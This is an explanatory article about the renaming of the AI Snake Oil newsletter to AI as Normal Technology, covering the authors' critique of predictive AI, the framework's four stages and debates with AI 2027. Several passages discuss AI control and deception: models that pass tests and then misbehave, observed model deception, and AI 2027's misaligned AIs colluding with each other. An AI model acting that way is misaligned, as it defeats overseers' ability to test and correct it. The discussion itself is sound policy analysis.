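# Renaming the AI Snake Oil newsletter to AI as Normal Technology

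## What was AI Snake Oil, and what did its authors say it had achieved?

On 9 September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, renamed their newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology, the title of an essay they had published that April. They said they were shifting their focus from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future.

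Snake oil is an American idiom for a fraudulent remedy. Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI snake oil" to mean AI applications that do not work as advertised, and perhaps cannot. Narayanan is a professor and directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor worked on machine learning at Facebook before starting a doctorate at Princeton. They ran the newsletter under the old name for three years and wrote a book with the same name. Both grew out of a set of lecture slides.

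### The slides and the civil-war papers

Narayanan gave the lecture at MIT in November 2019. He began with software that scores job applicants from a 30-second video. The vendors claimed to assess personality and suitability from body language and speech patterns, not from what the applicant said. *How to recognize AI snake oil* called one such product "essentially an elaborate random number generator". Narayanan hypothesized that employers bought it anyway because "AI" is an umbrella term. Some of the technologies under it had made remarkable progress, and vendors used the prestige of those technologies to sell quite different products. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, has nothing in common with a tool that claims to predict job performance.

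He then sorted AI tasks by how accurately a machine could ever perform them. He saw fast progress in perception tasks, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech, because they have right answers that a program can learn from enough examples. He expected programs that automate judgment, such as those that detect hate speech or grade essays, to always make some errors, because reasonable people disagree about the correct decision. He called the prediction of social outcomes "fundamentally dubious", and included in this category tools that forecast who will reoffend, who will do well in a job and which children are at risk.

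Narayanan's main evidence was a competition run by the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues. The 457 researchers who took part received about 13,000 pieces of information on each family in a long-running study and tried to predict how the children would fare. Predictions were scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for every child. Narayanan thought most people would expect scores between 0.5 and 0.8. None of the entries predicted well, and the best was barely better than a simple linear formula with four variables. From this and similar results, he concluded that AI does not predict social outcomes substantially better than a score calculated by hand from a few factors, and he presented this claim as falsifiable.

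He put the slides online on 19 November 2019, expecting the usual handful of academic readers. People downloaded them tens of thousands of times. Within two days he had 40 to 50 invitations to turn the talk into an article or a book, but he did not think he knew enough for a book.

Kapoor joined Narayanan in the work, and in the autumn of 2020 he took Limits to Prediction, a course Narayanan taught with Salganik. The class examined whether everything becomes predictable given enough data. In almost every field they read about, from children's school results to geopolitical events, forecasters had run into strong limits whatever method they used. Civil war looked like the exception, because political scientists had reported in several recent papers that machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, far outperformed older statistical methods at predicting where it would break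 out.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) checked research on predicting civil war for errors. A systematic search found 124 papers, and they examined the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, tested the predictions on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed that complex machine learning outperformed logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability.

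The errors were all forms of leakage, in which a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, making its score too high. One medical study, for example, predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the civil-war analyses, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, the gap between the methods shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals, and a reviewer could not have caught any of the errors by reading the text.

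Nine of the 12 papers also compared methods without giving a significance test or margin of uncertainty. One paper, which had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, reported a score of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a plausible range of 0.66 to 0.95.

Kapoor and Narayanan could only rerun papers that shared their code and data. The rest of the literature remains untested, though there is little reason to expect the unshared analyses to have fewer errors. Leakage also occurred outside political science. They gathered earlier reviews from 17 fields, including medicine and computer security, that together reported it in 329 papers.

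### What the authors set out to do in 2022

By then the two had a book contract with Princeton University Press and planned to write in public as they went. Their *FAQ about the book and our writing process* (October 2024) dates the newsletter's launch to the middle of 2022. *One year update* (September 2023) puts the launch "almost exactly a year" earlier, which suggests August or September 2022.

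In the launch post, *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*, they said they hoped mainly to raise the question of "whether and when AI works at all" in the public mind. Over the previous five years, they wrote, the idea that AI is often biased had gone from fringe to common, and even companies had reluctantly accepted it. They welcomed that but thought it could distract from the more basic question of whether AI works. They also advised buyers of AI products to ask critical questions and walk away from incoherent answers, citizens to protest when an opaque algorithm decides something about them, and engineers to refuse to build snake oil.

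An early follow-up, *A sneak peek into the book*, set a goal much harder to reach than public awareness, which was to change what companies do. Activists had already made companies answer for bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted a similar shift for accuracy. They argued that a company should have to show that its system works before anyone deploys it, and should let outsiders audit its claims.

### Predictive and generative AI

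The same follow-up has the clearest example of the distinction between generative and predictive AI, on which the whole project is based. Generative AI produces text or images, as the chatbot ChatGPT does. In April 2022 people were sharing a realistic picture of an astronaut on a horse, which the generative program DALL-E 2 had made from a one-line description. Predictive AI forecasts what an individual will do. COMPAS, for example, estimates whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial, and officials use the estimate to make decisions about that defendant. Both kinds learn patterns from data, and both are called AI.

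In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged by COMPAS. Narayanan and Kapoor drew attention to a different finding, published by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in 2018. COMPAS used 137 pieces of information about a defendant and was right about 65 per cent of the time. A logistic regression using only the defendant's age and number of prior offences was right about 67 per cent of the time, a difference within the margin of error. People with no background in criminal justice did about as well. Even the 65 per cent figure may overstate the tool's accuracy, as Narayanan had pointed out in his slides, because the records show who was arrested again, not who committed a crime. Some of the apparent skill could come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

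They explain the gap between the two systems by noting that a program learning to recognise faces can check each guess against a known answer, and will improve with more data and computing power. The other system has to predict a defendant's next year, which has not happened yet. A layoff or a large emergency room bill can change the course of a life, and a questionnaire filled in beforehand will not include it. They therefore think better software will not remove the limit, because it lies in the social world.

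COMPAS's 65 per cent accuracy is better than a coin toss, whereas Narayanan thought the video-scoring product was random noise. But its accuracy gives a court no reason to use it, because the court could do as well by doing a sum on paper with two facts, and the defendant could check it. The authors' term "snake oil" therefore covers products that do nothing as well as products that do far less than the seller promises.

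They were therefore broadly negative about predictive AI and broadly positive, in the long run, about generative AI. They thought generative AI was useful to essentially every knowledge worker, though its rollout had been chaotic. In Princeton Engineering's interview *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan said that generative AI got the headlines but predictive AI had by far the greater effect on people's lives. He gave the example of a system that forecasts that a patient needs exactly 17 days in hospital, after which an insurer stops paying even if the patient still needs care. In hiring, an applicant rejected by one vendor's software may be rejected by every employer that uses it.

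### A book for the lasting part, a newsletter for the rest

Princeton University Press published *AI Snake Oil* on 24 September 2024. Two of its eight chapters cover how predictive AI fails in practice and whether those failures can be fixed. Others trace the seven decades of research behind generative AI, examine the claim that advanced AI threatens human existence, and give seven reasons why AI will not fix content moderation on social media. Towards the end, the authors ask why myths about AI persist. They blame companies, researchers and journalists for supplying the hype, and say that buyers create demand for it because, as they put it, broken AI appeals to broken institutions.

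Because AI changes quickly, a book about it risked being out of date when it was published. *AI Snake Oil is now available to preorder* explains that Kapoor and Narayanan guarded against this by asking whether each paragraph would still be relevant in five years. The book contained the foundational knowledge readers need to tell progress from hype, while the newsletter carried commentary on new developments, with very little overlap between the two. Until the rename, the newsletter's front page described this division under the tagline "Debunking AI hype".

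The newsletter's early posts fit the tagline. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, published in September 2022, drew on more than 50 articles from major publications to list common ways reporters mislead readers, such as repeating press releases or illustrating stories with robots. In November, the authors criticized a tool that Toronto had used to predict when a public beach would be safe for swimming. In December, they wrote about the newly released ChatGPT, calling it a "bullshit generator" in the headline and "amazingly useful" in the subtitle.

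### What they listed in September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor described what the old project had achieved in a short September 2025 update to the book's page, *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, rather than in that month's post announcing the new name. They wrote that in the year since publication they had given talks and podcast interviews, released exercises to accompany the book, and added a preface and an epilogue to the paperback. *Nature* had named the book one of its ten best of 2024, Bloomberg one of its 49 best, and *Forbes* one of its ten must-read technology books. The update also mentions many positive reviews, including one in *The New Yorker*.

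The reception was a little more mixed. In *The New Yorker*, Joshua Rothman described the authors as deeply skeptical about what AI can achieve, and added that perhaps they shouldn't be. Alexya Martinez, reviewing the book for an academic journalism quarterly, thought it paid too little attention to countries outside the West.

The newsletter had 13,000 subscribers in September 2023, when *TIME* named both authors to its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. It had more than 25,000 when the book went on preorder the following year, and over 61,000 by July 2025, shortly before the rename. The book sold about 8,000 copies in roughly its first week.

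This output and its reception bear on the first of the 2022 aims, since a widely read book and a newsletter with tens of thousands of subscribers must have introduced many people to the question of whether AI works. They have little bearing on the second. The authors did not claim in the update that dubious AI products had become rarer, or that vendors now had to prove their products' accuracy before selling to a court or an employer. In the launch post they had written that the uses that worried them, criminal risk prediction and hiring, had "massively expanded", and nothing in the update suggests that this had reversed. When Kapoor spoke to Princeton Engineering after the book came out, he still described a world in which people easily recognise and discard AI snake oil as something to build toward.

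Some of their work aimed more directly at the rules. Kapoor's CV (2025) lists a joint statement to a congressional forum in 2023 on the urgent need for accountability in predictive AI, and a session on the same subject for the Senate AI Caucus in 2024. The September update doesn't mention either one.

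## Why did they change the name, and did they change their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the new name in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the post that introduced AI as Normal Technology to subscribers. The response to their April 2025 essay had surprised them. They wrote that the essay "quickly became the most influential thing either of us had ever done", and they took this as a strong signal to spend more time on the medium-term future of AI, a topic they thought attracted speculation.

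They had already published two follow-up essays, *AGI is not a milestone* in May and *Could AI slow science?* in July. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no threshold of capability, not even artificial general intelligence (AGI), will bring sudden effects. AGI roughly means AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person. They also planned to expand the April essay into a book, finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. As of July 2026, they were still turning the 15,000-word essay into a book, according to *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan's (2026) keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul.

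### What they stated and what a reader may infer

Narayanan and Kapoor cited press coverage to support their claim of influence. In the month before the rename, *The New York Times* ran three opinion pieces that discussed the essay in depth, one co-written by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *The Economist*, *The New Yorker*, *Prospect* and *MIT Technology Review* had covered it too. The two men had also talked to people in charge of AI strategy in various industries, who already held similar views but had begun to doubt themselves because of the hype.

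They put some of the essay's success down to luck. The essay appeared two weeks after AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI far surpasses human abilities within a few years. They said the timing was a coincidence, since they had planned publication around a symposium at the Knight First Amendment Institute, but they thought it played a big role. Journalists now had two opposed accounts of the future to compare. *The New Yorker* contrasted them, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) begins with AI 2027.

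Interest rose again in August 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor found the renewed interest strange, because their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its capabilities keep improving fast. So some of the attention they took as a signal probably came from readers who, they say, had misunderstood the essay.

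The essay's reception can't fully explain the name change, because the book plan came first. When the essay came out on 15 April, its subtitle in AI Snake Oil was "A new paper that we will expand into our next book". The response may still have persuaded the authors to devote the whole newsletter to the subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to debunk claims about AI since the name change. They did not write that they had given up on debunking or considered the job done, and a good part of the announcement debunks popular statistics about how fast people are adopting AI. The essays they have selected for new readers include a January 2026 fact-check of a famous saying about what is hard for computers, and a May 2026 post, written with colleagues, questioning whether Google's AI agents really built an operating system for $916.

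In the announcement, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had been wrong about one thing. They had thought AI only seemed to be arriving faster than earlier technologies because of a cognitive bias. But people who went online in the 1990s had waited years for computers to become affordable, and had often tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before paying for it. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought that most people were deciding not to, and that working habits and organisations would take as long as ever to change.

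### The essays of 2024

The newsletter had begun to turn towards AI's future more than a year before the rename. Four of the eleven posts that AI Snake Oil published between 3 June and 18 December 2024 were mainly about where AI was heading. In the first, in June, the authors argued that there was virtually no chance that building larger models alone would lead to AGI.

The second was *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in July. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor asked how anyone could justify a figure for the chance that AI wipes out humanity. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from earlier crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can use physics to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid strike, but they have no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and their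 estimates vary widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting expert at 0.38 per cent.

A forecaster's track record can't settle the matter either. The authors imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 per cent. The second might overstate the risk of a rare disaster ten-thousandfold. But the two differ only on very unlikely events, so their average scores would be only about 0.0001 apart under one common scoring rule. Scores for individual forecasts vary far more, so it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better.

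Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They called the essay the first in a series based on an upcoming paper, and promised to argue later that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. They did not name the paper, but the April 2025 essay makes a very similar argument.

In August they wrote *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. Companies were planning to spend a trillion dollars on hardware and data centres and had relatively little to show for it. The article named cost, reliability, privacy, security and the user interface as five obstacles to a useful consumer product. An AI travel agent that books the right destination only nine times out of ten, for example, will fail as a product. Even if developers overcame all five, organisations would have to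 fit AI into their work and train people to use it, which the authors expected to take a decade or more.

The last of the four, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, came closest to the later framework. In late 2024, news reports claimed that three leading developers had run into problems with their next models, and many people in the industry abruptly decided that scaling, or improving models by making them larger and training them on more data, was over. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that this was premature, although two of them had warned against the opposite belief that summer. They also argued that the question mattered less than people supposed, because AI's effects depended on how quickly companies built products and people adopted them. They pointed out that the technology behind the web had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but it took another one or two decades to realise the potential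 of web applications.

Meanwhile, the newsletter continued its older kind of work with a November 2024 post on whether the UK algorithm that matches donated livers to patients systematically excludes younger people. On their page of selected essays, Narayanan and Kapoor list that post under AI Snake Oil and the July essay on extinction forecasts among the foundations of the new framework. They sorted the essays in hindsight, but the dates show that the two projects overlapped for most of 2024.

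Two later reviewers found both projects in the book. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, called *AI Snake Oil* "two books in one" and said its title describes only the half about predictive AI. He found the other half surprisingly bullish about generative AI, and saw early versions of the later arguments in the book's fifth chapter. Collins (2026) drew the same contrast in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*. He thought the book's arguments against an existential threat were less developed than the rest, but noted that Narayanan and Kapoor had since developed them much further.

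The authors therefore mainly changed what they wrote about. They did not go from thinking AI a fraud to thinking it powerful. Ohm, however, did notice a change in tone. He read the book's main message as being that the people now in charge of AI should not decide its future. He thought the later essays were less fervent, since they recommend milder measures such as funding research on AI risks and promoting competition.

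### Why "normal"?

The authors would have preferred to call the essay "AI as Technology", but feared that this would not convey its purpose. They wanted an alternative to what they call the superintelligence worldview, which treats AI as an exception to everything known about earlier technologies, and they used "normal" to mark the contrast. They argued that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, which they considered a very weak claim. They did not mean to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

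The title also leaves out "a" deliberately. "AI as *a* normal technology" would suggest a single invention, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but Narayanan and Kapoor meant the whole range of technologies that people call AI, and similar ones that go by other names. Using the term this broadly is a little odd given their earlier work, which blamed the umbrella term "AI" for letting vendors of bad products benefit from the reputation of good ones. The two positions are compatible because the new framework concerns how any kind of AI comes to affect society once it works, even though whether a product works depends on which kind it uses.

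They also reject the label of AI skeptics. In the announcement they wrote that their view could seem skeptical only to people inside the Silicon Valley bubble, since the essay's second sentence compares AI to electricity. They place their expectations for AI's effect on jobs towards the aggressive end of economists' predictions. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan repeated that they were not skeptics and put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. He added that he did not mean AI was normal in the way a hammer or a toothbrush is.

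### Objections to the name

Some subscribers welcomed the announcement, but others disliked the new name. One said that it sounded too much like technological optimism and that the old name had suggested more rigorous criticism. Another agreed and found the change jarring in a dystopian political climate.

The announcement answers the charge of optimism fairly well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their point was not "nothing to see here, move along". They expected AI, like cars and social media, to have effects that nobody could work out from the technology alone. They gave the example of "AI psychosis", delusions that seem to develop or worsen in conversation with a flattering chatbot, which had surprised most observers. They thought AI was a more serious challenge for governments than a predictable technology would be, because such harms are hard to foresee.

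They have less of an answer for readers who valued the newsletter as a watchdog. Their list of selected essays includes ten published after the announcement. None is about software that scores defendants or job applicants, the products that worried the authors most in 2022. The ten essays cover software engineers, lawyers, government policy and tests of AI agents, among other subjects. Subscribers who signed up for exposés of dubious products lost something, even if the authors' opinion of those products hadn't changed.

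Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, made a sharper objection in a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). She asked what had changed between "snake oil" and "normal". Perhaps AI now worked as advertised, which she denied, or perhaps society had become so used to fraud and deception from powerful technology companies that they seemed normal. She acknowledged that the book never called all AI snake oil, that the authors had adopted the new framework to counter hype, and that she might be reading them ungenerously. But she thought the word "normal" placed AI in a long line of mundane technologies and implied that technology inevitably moves towards progress. She cited the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers tend to serve the interests of owners and government agencies.

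Narayanan and Kapoor answer much of this in their writing. The old name referred to particular products, such as hiring software, and the new one refers to AI as a whole, so someone can call AI a normal technology even if hiring software hasn't improved. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that a technology's own logic decides its effects, and they said in the announcement that people and institutions can still bring about radically different futures. They agree with Watters that the outcome is not inevitable.

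Her point about power is harder to dismiss. A comparison with electricity doesn't settle who will control AI or profit from it. Ohm, who admires the new name and thinks it could become a catchphrase, has a similar complaint. He wanted less discussion of how to help society absorb harm and more of how AI strengthens companies that he thinks are already too powerful.

Other readers have called "normal" a misnomer, given how large a transformation the authors expect. Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. These readers argue that even the industrial revolution is too small a comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved into mental work, and it is not obvious where they would go if machines took over that too.

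Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "normal" fully answers the objection, because they count electricity and the internet as normal and have said repeatedly that the word does not mean mundane. But if they have to keep saying so, the name does not convey what they mean. Narayanan conceded in the keynote that people hear "normal", assume they know what it means and misunderstand. Ohm thought the misunderstanding could be constructive, since the word tempers grand claims and puts the burden of proof on those who think AI will be unlike every earlier technology.

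The definition cannot settle whether AI would still be comparable to earlier technologies if it could do most mental work. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, the statement promised in the announcement, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) agreed with members of the AI 2027 team that AI is mostly a normal, tool-like technology until a strong form of AGI arrives. Both sides can therefore accept the name for now, but they disagree about how long it will fit. The newsletter still had the name in November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They summarised STABL's worldview in four theses, which describe advanced AI as "transformative" and do not use the word "normal".

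## How does the framework reject both utopian and catastrophic forecasts?

Some forecasters expect AI to cure nearly all diseases within a few years, while others expect it to escape human control and perhaps end human life. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both views treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent, that determines its own future. They reject that premise, so they see no reason to expect the technology by itself to bring either utopia or catastrophe.

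"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe treating it as a tool that people can and should control. A reader could accept the description and still doubt the prediction. The authors gave no probabilities and described what they saw as the median outcome. They also did not try to predict what would follow a world with AI far more advanced than today's. They wrote that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

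Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the idea of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but modern knowledge and tools make them "superintelligent" by comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

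### From a new method to a changed society

The framework divides the path from a technical advance to a social effect into four stages. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example of each stage and a way to measure it.

| Stage | What happens | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests |
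| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps professionals |
| Adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and habits adapt | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

At the invention stage, herding is the main limit on speed. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to gain recognition in fields that publish more. However, their conclusion doesn't depend on this limit.

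Innovation is slow because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That process took over two decades because safety limited how far they could expand each round of testing. Benchmarks hide this problem. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but answering exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work.

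People then need time to learn a product and change their routines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. In dangerous work, safety rules slow adoption further.

Diffusion takes longest. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

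A large advance at one stage of a process can have a modest effect overall. If a hypothetical drug takes four years to discover and eight to test in clinical trials, using AI to cut discovery to one year reduces the total from twelve years to nine. A 75 per cent cut in discovery time therefore shortens the wait for the drug by only 25 per cent. Even instant discovery would leave an eight-year wait. The example assumes that AI cannot shorten the trials, and much of the dispute with the framework's critics is about assumptions of this kind.

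When Narayanan and Kapoor announced the new name, AI as Normal Technology, they restated their thesis more simply, saying that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it. Companies, governments and individuals therefore have many opportunities to act and need not worry as much about how fast capabilities improve. They thought this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

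### The economic argument and the safety argument

The authors say that their conclusions about the economy and about safety rest on largely different arguments, and that a reader can consistently accept one set of conclusions without the other.

The economic argument is that better capabilities do not remove the barriers to diffusion, and that once a machine can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its market value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan's slides give radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although Narayanan knew of no specific ability at which radiologists beat AI. He suggested that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing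 share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system would be harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power. They recommend methods from ordinary engineering and computer security, such as audits, automatic shut-offs, and giving a system access only to what its task requires. They point out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether a marketer or a criminal will send it. Email filters and browser protections therefore do more against fraud than training the model to refuse.

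Narayanan and Kapoor treat catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They answer that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be kept in use, let alone given more important work. This argument is strong against a system that misunderstands instructions, but weaker against one that behaves well during tests and misbehaves later, since such a system would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a model's internals and keep other defences in place.

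"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks through measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It prefers this to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through measures such as licences for building powerful models and bans on releasing them openly. The authors think such restrictions would concentrate the market in a few companies, so that a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it, much as computer worms spread among Windows machines in the 2000s. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend those proposals, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

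### AI 2027 and the missing middle

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would affect the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence would arrive soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues found most claims about the future frustratingly vague, so they wrote a concrete scenario, drawing on trends, war games and expert feedback.

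The scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and each generation helps to build a better one. The adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms makes little difference. In the worst branch, the United States and China rely on misaligned AIs to defend against each other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. In another branch, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through.

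Many readers have looked for a position between the two accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard because the accounts disagree about what causes what. The speed of research matters most if capabilities alone can overcome every obstacle, and much less if they can't. Borrowing from both accounts risks producing what they call an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

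Policies for different AI risks can also conflict. Defending against a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who misuse AI often means making powerful AI more widely available. Still, "AI as Normal Technology" separates its economic and safety arguments, which leaves some room for the middle position that AI will spread slowly through the economy but be hard to control.

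### Scott Alexander's response

Alexander answered the essay for the team behind the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He mainly argued that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that calculations about what it can't do will no longer apply. In his view, the usual barriers to diffusion hardly slow AI companies down, because they face little regulation and know how to use AI. Once they have superintelligence, they can use it against the remaining barriers, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The trials in the drug example would then no longer have to take eight years.

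Alexander also saw no reason why the limits of AI should lie near the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that an observer in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits. Researchers later found "superforecasters" who did better, and then better ways of combining forecasts. Similarly, he argued that since a teenager learns to drive in a few months, the decades that self-driving cars needed may only show how inefficiently current AI learns from data.

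Alexander thought control would be valuable while AI remains close to human level but would fail against much more capable AI. He also objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had left military AI out of their analysis, although the military is central to any arms race and relies on civilian AI companies. Even so, he described them as perhaps "75% allies", since both sides wanted transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

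Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September that the response mostly failed to address their actual claims. They had never claimed that evolution fixed human abilities at some maximum. In their view, people owe their abilities to tools, including AI, so better AI will often improve human forecasting too. They doubted that forecasting resembles chess, where sheer computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They also thought self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system.

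The reply deals well with Alexander's point about evolution. It is less convincing on self-improvement, because Alexander had argued that a capable enough AI could remove those outside obstacles by influencing the people responsible for them. Whether it could depends partly on how persuasive AI can become, so the framework depends more on its prediction about persuasion than the short treatment suggests. The authors also conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

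### Is a slow revolution normal, and is the thesis trivial?

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes the technology normal, because slow adoption shows that institutions are slow and reveals little about the technology itself. The post argues that AI does some of the thinking, while earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their own ideas.

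Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this because they do not claim that AI resembles electricity in every respect. Gradual change matters to them because it gives people time to respond. But that time helps only if people can still change course later, and slow diffusion can't guarantee that they can.

The same author also attacks the comparison between AI and people who use AI. If every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the human team, AI alone can never outperform the team. In chess, teams of humans and computers once beat computers alone, but by about 2013, the author writes, the human had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but they answer that most tasks are not like chess. That claim can be tested for each task by checking whether the human still adds anything.

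Other readers find the thesis almost tautological, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because few people would deny that a technology has to leave the laboratory before it changes society. They reply that two worldviews can contradict each other while each seems obvious to those who hold it, so theirs is still worth stating. This reply is fair, but it defends only the general outlook. Kokotajlo and Alexander could accept all four stages and point out that an AI company using its own model for research has already deployed it. The framework's substance is in its riskier claims that external limits will hold however capable AI becomes and that controlling AI doesn't require solving alignment.

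### What both camps agreed in November 2025

The joint statement by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen shows how much of their outlook the two sides share. It came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together, wrote the first draft.

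The five defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. They shared the view that AI is normal until strong AGI arrives, though the AI 2027 team expected it to stop being normal somewhat earlier. All five agreed that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

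The signatories thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They did not expect strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, all at least two years later than their estimates when they published the scenario. The group also expected that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. That prediction already looks wrong, at least for mathematics, because an OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

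They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They supported independent audits and more technical expertise in government, and warned that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed with AI 2027 about what happens later. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They thought strong AGI could not emerge in a laboratory because it would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of its development. AI 2027 predicted that progress would speed up dramatically once AI fully automated AI research. It also predicted that forms of control other than alignment would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, and so treated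 alignment as essential.

### A second opponent

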